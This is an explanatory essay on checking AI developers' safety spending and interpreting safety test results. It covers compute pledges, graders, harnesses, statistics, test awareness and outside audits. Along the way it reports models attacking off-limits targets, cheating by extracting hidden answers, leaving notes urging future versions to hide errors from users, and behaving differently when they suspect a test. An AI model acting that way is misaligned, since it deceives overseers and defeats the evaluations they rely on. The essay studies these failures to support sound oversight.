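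According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team received its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between these reassessments, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. One disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. The company did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

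In an August 2024 post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* (2024), Altman described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". At about the same time, OpenAI told US senators that it had always intended the commitment to cover the whole company and was still honouring it.

The announcement partly supports this account. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, and described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current products, misuse, disinformation and bias. That wording covers alignment research in other departments but not filtering ChatGPT's replies. In the invented budget above, counting all safety efforts instead of only superintelligence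 alignment would be like moving from the 2% line to the 10% or 20% line.

Kahn's sources are good evidence that the Superalignment team got much less than it expected. They agree with one another and with Leike, who spoke under his own name. They are weaker evidence about the company as a whole, since people on one team might not know what every other team was using. The four years also don't end until July 2027. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, the company could deliver all 80 units of the more generous reading with a tenth of its fourth-year computing power. OpenAI could therefore give the team named in the announcement very little computing power and still keep the literal promise.

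To settle the matter, OpenAI would have needed to record, on the day of the announcement, how many chip-hours it had secured and for which dates. Microsoft, its main supplier at the time, could have confirmed that number. OpenAI would also have needed to list the projects that counted and set a minimum for each year. Usage is easier to check, because large computing clusters run a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and normally logs who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. An auditor could add up the logged hours for the listed projects, then inspect a sample of jobs to check that those labelled "alignment" were alignment work.

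A log of refused requests would also have helped, because a low total alone doesn't show whether a team was denied chips or didn't need more. A team of 25 might be unable to use a fifth of a large company's chips. Kahn's sources described refusals anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back a former employee's vested shares for criticising it. Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. Still, outsiders without access to a record depend on witnesses, and these witnesses had a financial reason to keep quiet.

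### Calls for a third, and what developers have stated since

Others have proposed higher shares. In October 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That month, scientists from China and Western countries at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety.

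For the invented developer, a third would be about $3.3 billion. Its safety spending falls short of that by $1.3 billion on the broadest count and by $3 billion on the narrowest. The two appeals may also differ in scope, because "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy, which the table leaves out. A law that required a third without listing which items count would mostly change how developers label their spending.

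The clearest share that a developer has recently stated is still Anthropic's 6% of research computing for its sample week in July 2026. It is more precise than OpenAI's pledge because it describes something that has already happened and gives a period and a base. But the base excludes the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing would be smaller. A week is also a short period. If a large training run had doubled research computing that week, the same safety work would have come to 3%. The figure is also not comparable with the one-third target, which is about money. Salaries may make up a larger part of the cost of safety research than of model training, in which case safety's share of spending would be higher than its share of computing.

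Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund is part of a larger plan to devote roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes, including gifts by its founders and employees. The fund may pay for charity, direct payments to groups of people or help for workers whom AI displaces, none of which necessarily makes a model safer.

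Grants to outside researchers are easier to verify than a developer's internal spending because the recipients also have records, and an outsider could ask each grantee how much it received. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. But the announcement gave only a combined total, so it doesn't show how much any one company contributed. The sum is also small, since $10 million is a thousandth of the invented developer's annual research budget.

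### Estimates from outside

Since developers rarely publish a share, outsiders have tried to infer one from things they can see: papers, people and bills.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) counted publications: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began only in 2023. Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve showing how each company's safety share changed over time. Anthropic's share fell markedly, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The 90% confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did, so a ranking of the three would be unreliable.

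The rounding matters for dual-purpose work. Ten papers that each have a 40% chance of being about safety would count as four safety papers if the probabilities were averaged, but rounding counts them as zero. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project, which Finke calls the biggest fault of the analysis.

Readers found other problems when Finke posted the analysis on a forum. One pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appear only on a separate alignment blog. That would make Anthropic's safety share look too low, and could produce some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety writing there over time. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. The same reader said that frontier developers rarely publish research that would improve their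 best models, which makes safety look like a larger share of every company's work than it is. I would not trust the method to estimate the size of a company's safety share, and I would trust it for trends only where the company's publishing habits have stayed the same.

A headcount requires a list of names and a rule for who belongs on it. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated at the time that the staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Outsiders can check names against public profiles and the author lists of papers, so this is the easiest of the three methods to repeat. But a headcount depends on job titles. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it reassigned the remaining members, so a count of that team dropped from 25 to zero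 even if some of them continued the same work. A headcount also misses safety work by engineers in other departments, and it leaves out computing power, the only subject of the 2023 pledge.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, divided the costs of three developers into computing for research, computing for customers, staff and everything else. Research computing made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses for 2025, 45% of MiniMax's for the first nine months of that year and 59% of Z.ai's for the first half. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, so Epoch AI could use their listing documents. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports and called its estimates somewhat speculative.

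That last estimate can now be checked against Anthropic's prospectus. Epoch AI's two computing items add up to $6.8 billion, which is fairly close for an outside estimate, at about 7% below the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later reported. Its total of $9.7 billion was 23% below the reported operating costs of $12.65 billion. Some of the gap is probably there because Epoch AI worked from a projected loss that excludes depreciation.

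Epoch AI's breakdown has no category for safety, though, so it gives at most an upper limit on safety spending. Multiplying its $4.1 billion figure for Anthropic's research computing by the 6% share from the sample week gives about $250 million a year. This is only a guess at the scale, because it applies a share from July 2026 to costs from 2025, and Anthropic and Epoch AI may define research differently.

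### How tax inspectors check research spending

Governments have decades of experience auditing what companies claim to spend on research. Many countries give tax credits for research, so companies tend to label ordinary engineering "research" to pay less tax.

The US research tax credit covers wages, supplies, rented computers and part of what a company pays contractors. To qualify, the work must try to resolve a technical uncertainty through a process of experimentation. The company's motive hardly matters, so work done for profit can qualify. Safety spending would likewise be easier to verify if it were defined by the work done rather than the motive. An inspector can find out whether a team tested a model's ability to help make a biological weapon much more easily than whether the team's work was "for safety".

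The US rules also deal with divided time. If qualifying research takes up at least 80% of an employee's work, the company may count all of her wages. Below 80%, it may count only the share she spends on that research. The rule saves a lot of paperwork, but it gives managers a reason to report that employees reach the threshold. If a safety credit had the same rule, companies would soon report many researchers as spending exactly 80% of their time on alignment.

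Many disputes over the research tax credit depend on records. In *Little Sandy Coal* (2023), a US appeals court refused the credit to the owner of a shipyard because the company had no principled way of showing how much of its employees' work was experimentation, though it may well have done real research. Most AI developers would have the same problem today if someone audited the share of their spending that goes to safety.

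British companies' claims for research tax relief contain large errors despite a legal definition of research, inspectors and penalties. The tax authority examined a random sample of claims and estimated that error and fraud made up about 17% of the relief it gave for 2020–21, or more than £1 billion. An AI developer that overstates the share of its spending that goes to safety gains reputation rather than money, so it may be less tempted to exaggerate. A law requiring a minimum share would increase the temptation.

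### Whether the share is worth checking

Estimating safety spending would be of little use if that spending had little to do with safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the connection. In its economic model, three developers race from AI that automates programming work on machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each starts by putting 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. The economic model sets the probability of catastrophe at 75%, which comes from an illustrative scenario, not a measurement.

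Gan then requires every developer to put 25% into safety. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. It would be 4.1% if they put the same 25% into safety but chose the common pace that was best for them as a group.

Delay is valuable in the model because it gives safety research time to catch up. But a developer that waits also lowers its chance of winning the market, so it accepts another month only if the month removes enough danger. Extra safety research leaves less danger for the month to remove, and the developer moves faster. There are diminishing returns as well. Safety learning, relative to the starting level, is

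½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

so five times as much computing power for safety produces only about 1.6 times as much learning.

These results still offer some encouragement for safety spending, since a fall in risk from 75% to 53.6% is a large improvement, even if a common pace would achieve far more. In a variant where safety research is a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if no developer sped up in response, but it falls only to 66% because they do, so racing cancels only about a quarter of the gain. The model probably also exaggerates how developers would respond to the 25% rule. They put 75% of their computing power into capability research and 25% into safety, which leaves none to serve customers. They can do this because Gan gives customer revenue no weight in their decisions, but real companies could not, because they have chips to pay for.

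Gan's calculation also assumes that the safety share is genuine. If a developer reaches 25% by relabeling existing work as safety, learning does not increase and the risk remains at 75%. Checking the share would therefore matter most if a rule required developers to spend a certain share on safety.

Spending figures have faults, but they are easier to check than results. Payrolls, supplier invoices and scheduler logs exist before anyone asks for them, while a statement that a risk is "low" depends entirely on judgement. Even so, the figures support only limited conclusions. A developer that spends 1% on safety, even under the broadest definition, can't be doing much expensive safety work, regardless of what it writes in its system cards, but one that reports 20% may be doing a great deal or may be using a generous definition. Changes are more informative than levels. If a company reported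 6% one year and 2% the next, under the same definition and over a full year each time, it would need to explain the drop.

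## What lies behind a published safety test result

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most aligned model. As evidence, the announcement cited a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will attack something it has no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

The description matches a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden string. It then planted a second string in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. The idea came from a hacking test in July, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A reader needs nine pieces of information to know what the 0% means.

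| Part of the result | What OpenAI discloses about this test |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Production cyber safeguards switched off |
| Harness | Where the bait was, but little about the model's tools and limits |
| Effort to draw out ability | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Tasks | The hardest ExploitGym problems, each with an off-limits shortcut |
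| Grader | Any attempt on the bait is a failure; how the grader detects one is less clear |
| Number of runs | Percentages, with no count in the text |
| Threshold | None |
| Decision | Astra is "better aligned", with a warning that zero attacks here don't prove it respects every boundary |

Even the figure for the older model, Sol, is 48% in the announcement but 55.4% in the card. In a slightly updated version of the test, which OpenAI added on 22 September, Sol attempted the attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%. The differences may come from changes to the test or to what counts as an attack. Sol does far worse than Astra on every figure, but anyone trying to replicate the 48% would first have to find out which test produced it.

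OpenAI's card is fairly open about safeguards and tasks but less consistent about harnesses and the number of runs. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies more on comparison, at least in its summary, which names ExploitGym and three other hacking tests and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. This identifies the models and tasks, but "substantially" is too imprecise for anyone to replicate the result. OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for each of its biology tests, while Anthropic defines its CB-2 weapons threshold in words. Evaluators said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standard governs what such reports include.

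### Version and safeguards

A developer usually has several versions of a model to test. These may include checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The choice of version can change the result, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly.

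One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the company treats a score of 80% as the threshold for concern. The model Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, but refused or only partly answered 16 others. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 54 questions, or 90.00%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Whether Astra exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how refusals are scored.

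Counting refusals as correct is cautious because it gives the highest score the model could have reached on those questions. OpenAI also ran helpful-only versions on its harder biology tests, and they scored about the same as the ordinary versions. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, for example, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35, both well below the mark of 0.60.

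Safeguards can also change how much better one model looks than another. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, where a careless agent might make an unauthorised purchase or leak data. Without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused such harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the instructions and less than three times with them. The results without instructions better reflect the models themselves, while those with instructions are closer to what a customer would experience.

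### Harness and effort

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can affect the result more than anything else. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out, tests ability rather than safety, but it shows this effect unusually clearly. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

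The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models: it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories so that they fit in memory. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter harness.

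Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol also scored higher with more memory. Keeping its reasoning between moves and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A similar proportional gain on the non-public games would have taken Sol from 7.8% to roughly 22%.

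Both harnesses are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models under equal conditions and the second to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The second is usually the important one for a danger test, because criminals won't limit themselves to a minimal harness. A developer has every reason to build the best harness when it wants to advertise a model, but it gains from a poor one when it hopes to stay below a danger threshold.

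The number of attempts has a similar effect. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking challenges several times each. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. The number of challenges solved at least once matters more when an attacker can easily keep trying, and the average matters more when a single failure would get the attacker caught. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵).

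OpenAI accepts that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Finding those improvements takes time. SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR.

### Tasks that mislead

One sentence in the instructions can change a test result more than a new generation of model can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked unrelated outside software projects, for instance by trying to insert malicious code. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

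A developer could publish either number truthfully. The lower one shows that Astra mostly obeys a clear rule. The higher one is probably a better guide to how Astra would behave in an office where nobody has written the rule down, although it comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model.

A model may also have seen the answers to old tasks during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects this score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. On a new set containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its success rate was 31.5%. Memory doesn't account for the whole difference, because the older test gives credit for partial progress, but the new figure is more informative.

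Some tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests that decide whether a solution works. For years it was a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A programmer who solved every problem but failed the faulty tests would therefore score around 84%. A model that scored much higher might have seen the answers, and the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

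The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems where failures were common. But in a danger test, failures count as evidence that a model is safe, so a broken task that rejects correct answers can make a dangerous model look harmless.

OpenAI has retired one of its own biology tests partly because of a leak. The test gave a model five candidate proteins, only one of which would bind to a target, without telling it how many were right. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". Astra itself scored 0.0%, against a threshold for concern of 30%. Picking one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time. If the test accepted any correct single choice, the zero probably reflects how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several proteins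 or none, more than its ability to identify the right one.

### Who marks the answers

The grader decides what counts as success, and that decision is hardest when the model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in 50% of attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

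| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task that it might have managed without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with days of programming when it instead found a flaw in the test, which is a worrying but different skill. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

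Most grading problems are smaller than this. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found that the model had solved three more problems on a web-research test in unintended ways. The correction lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Developers increasingly use another model as the grader, often one of their own. To predict how its new model, Astra, would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own employees and had Astra write the last turn. One model simulated the responses of the software tools, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To check whether the replays were realistic, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol try to tell them from the originals. It mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

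Model graders make much larger tests possible, because no company could pay people to read that many transcripts carefully. But a grader may share blind spots with the model it grades if the two learned from similar data. If both treat it as normal for a model to use a password it comes across while fixing a bug, the grader won't report this, and running the grader again will only repeat the mistake.

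Human review helps, but it can also bias the results. In later tests of Astra, the grader reported one attack on the planted string and one attempt to get around a safety check. People read both transcripts and decided that they were false alarms, and they may well have been right. But if reviewers read only the runs that a grader marks as failures, they can remove false alarms but can't find failures the grader missed, so their review can only lower the failure count.

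In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and the company disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

A grader's mistakes could make the published share higher than the true one. If Claude led 200 of 1,000 pieces of work and the grader recognised 90% of those, it would count 180. If it also wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the other 800, it would add 80. The published share would be 26%, although the true share is 20%.

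A grader that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of other people's work would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing, but Anthropic reported under 1%. So if the same grader rated both February and August, and the work was about equally hard to classify, false credit can't explain much of the rise. Those are significant conditions, though. Work that Claude half-led may have become much more common by August, and the rating of such work depends on how the grader interprets "leads". Anthropic could test the grader by having people classify a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, then publishing how often the two agreed. Ratings from another company's model would also help, though both models may make some of the same mistakes.

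### Chance and selection

The meaning of a result of zero failures depends on the number of trials. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and a rate just below that remains plausible. For any large number of trials with no failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

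OpenAI tested whether misleading notifications could push its "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, into inappropriate actions. It observed none in 151 tasks and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00%. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the test had, since the upper bound on the failure rate for similar tasks is about 2%.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If a developer builds 300 trials by rewording ten scenarios thirty times each, and the reworded versions tend to succeed or fail together, it learns little more than it would from ten trials. The upper bound for ten trials without a failure is 26%.

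Small tests give imprecise estimates even when they detect something. Three successes in 10 runs is a rate of 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the danger threshold were 50%, nobody could tell from this result whether the model was above or below it. OpenAI tested whether dots adapt when their permissions change during a task, and the dots passed in 45 of 49 cases, a rate of 91.8% with an interval of roughly 80% to 98%.

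Large tests can measure even rare events quite well. In OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks, the monitor gave 34 serious flags to Astra and 73 to Sol. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, that split would be nearly four standard deviations from an equal one. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, even if the monitor is inaccurate.

Selective reporting can make a model look safer than it is, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, and its developer runs the same 100-case test five times. The results will vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the true rate, so a developer that publishes only that result will typically report about 6.5%. An auditor who checked only the published run would not detect the selection,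 because the logs of that run would be accurate.

Picking an extreme result isn't always self-serving. OpenAI reported the higher of two scores on the protein test above, which makes Astra look more dangerous. The safest practice is to decide the number of runs beforehand and publish all of them, so readers don't have to guess the developer's motive.

### When a model recognises the test

Mythos 5.2's remarks about being tested raised the worry that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of them, so even an honest developer will publish a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises half, the published rate will be half the true rate.

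Developers estimate how often a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In the coding replay, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The rates were much higher when Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because Astra remarked on being tested so often and Apollo had only three days with it, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

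A model can say that it suspects a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol again using only the replayed tasks in which neither had shown signs of suspicion. Astra received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in those tasks, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Its advantage should have shrunk if the suspicion it voiced had been improving its results.

It is harder to rule out that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model of that name could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention the difference. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. When the person seemed to work for an AI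 company, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. A drop in remarks about being tested could therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests, or that they mention it less.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes because it had correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside projects only when it rightly believed they were fake, the 12% rate would overstate the danger. The institute is still investigating. A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated is not a reliable excuse, because models from other companies have wrongly described real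 surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

### From a score to a decision

A score is a reason to act when it crosses a threshold, but thresholds are also uncertain. For another of its biology tests, OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score in a group of 12 experts. With so few people, that figure depends heavily on two or three of them. Astra scored 48.44% before any adjustment for refusals, so a small shift in the threshold wouldn't change its result, but it could for a model that scored 37%. For the more severe "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI set the thresholds for its three newest tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

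The developer then has to combine the results. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of OpenAI's four tests for the "High" level in biology, and the company treated it as High as a precaution. It passed none of the four tests for the "Critical" level, so OpenAI decided it didn't need Critical safeguards. Both decisions are reasonable on those scores, but they would be easier to check if OpenAI had stated in advance how many tests a model must pass and how it would treat tests that may have become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI believes this may be true of two of the High tests.

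Sometimes the headline measurement has almost no effect on the conclusion. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, even though METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was sensible because its own measurement had failed, but replicating METR's test would not have checked its conclusion.

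In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic assessed the model's alignment risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This approach saves repeating a long assessment for every release, but any mistake in the judgement on Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5, however carefully Anthropic tested the newer model. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty because of what its models had done during cyber evaluations.

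## Outside evaluators and auditors

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. They can catch many false or misleading reports, but how many depends mostly on what the developer lets them see.

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model misbehaved in 2% of 1,000 test runs. The developer may have tested a safer version than the one it released. It may have run the test five times and published the best result, or deleted some of the failures. Or the 2% may be accurate, but the company is running a more dangerous model internally that the card leaves out.

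### What each kind of check can catch

Anyone can check the system card for figures that disagree, like the different rates OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for tests that appeared in earlier cards but are missing from this one. All four misleading reports would pass this check because each is consistent on paper.

An evaluator who tests the public model has the same access as any customer. Most evaluators had no better access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. She can write 300 scenarios and count the failures. If the model really misbehaves 2% of the time, she should see about 6 failures, and 30 would be almost impossible by chance. A count that high could expose a developer that had tested a safer version, provided her scenarios are about as likely to provoke misbehavior as the developer's. But filters may block her requests before they reach the model, so she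 learns little about what a thief with a copy of the weights could do. The developer can also change its filters or hidden instructions at any time, which gives it an innocent explanation if her result differs from its own.

For pre-release tests, developers give evaluators unfinished versions of the model, often with the filters off and sometimes in a helpful-only form. Evaluators try to draw out dangerous abilities while the company can still delay the launch. They rarely have much time. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra and cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. *Expanding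 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

A test like this can prove that a model has an ability its developer denied, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. The model can also change after the test. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the public release, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and the company itself compared them with results from the final version. Evaluators would also fail to catch a developer that published only the best of five runs, because they don't see the other four.

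Reviewers of internal evidence may see test logs, unpublished results and risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning, and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated without waiting for a new release. Reviewers with this kind of access would find the invented developer's internal model unless the developer hid it, and the other four runs if they asked for every log.

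Some evidence appears only during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions that advised them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this itself, and evaluators who saw only the finished model would probably not have found out otherwise. A reviewer of internal files could still miss such evidence if the company chose which files to send, and would miss any failures whose records the company had already deleted.

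Evaluators who work inside the company can look for evidence the company didn't hand over. If 1,000 test runs should use about 2,000 chip-hours but the scheduler logged 10,000, the company has to explain the other 8,000. Evaluators can also question staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

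A developer could fool even these evaluators by running a dangerous project on separate machines, but everyone involved would have to keep quiet, which is much harder than leaving a paragraph out of a system card.

### The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing a public model would not count as an audit. The two parts can produce different results. For example, an auditor might confirm a developer's report that 400 employees can copy its model's weights, but find that its security falls short of the standard.

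The scheme covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors are supposed to examine the whole company, because they could assess one product correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. For example, a developer may guard its public chatbot well while giving an internal model broad permissions and little supervision.

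The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are the authors' loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence the auditor needs | What could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off; its reasoning; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Any deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
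| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; full safety arguments; interviews across departments | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs; faults in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
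| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure; hardware inspections; unannounced visits; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has foreseen |

AAL-1 resembles the limited assurance that a reviewer gives on company accounts, since both rely heavily on what managers say. The invented developer's best-of-five result would probably pass an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, read samples of its logs, and use statistical tests to check whether the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose cherry-picked results.

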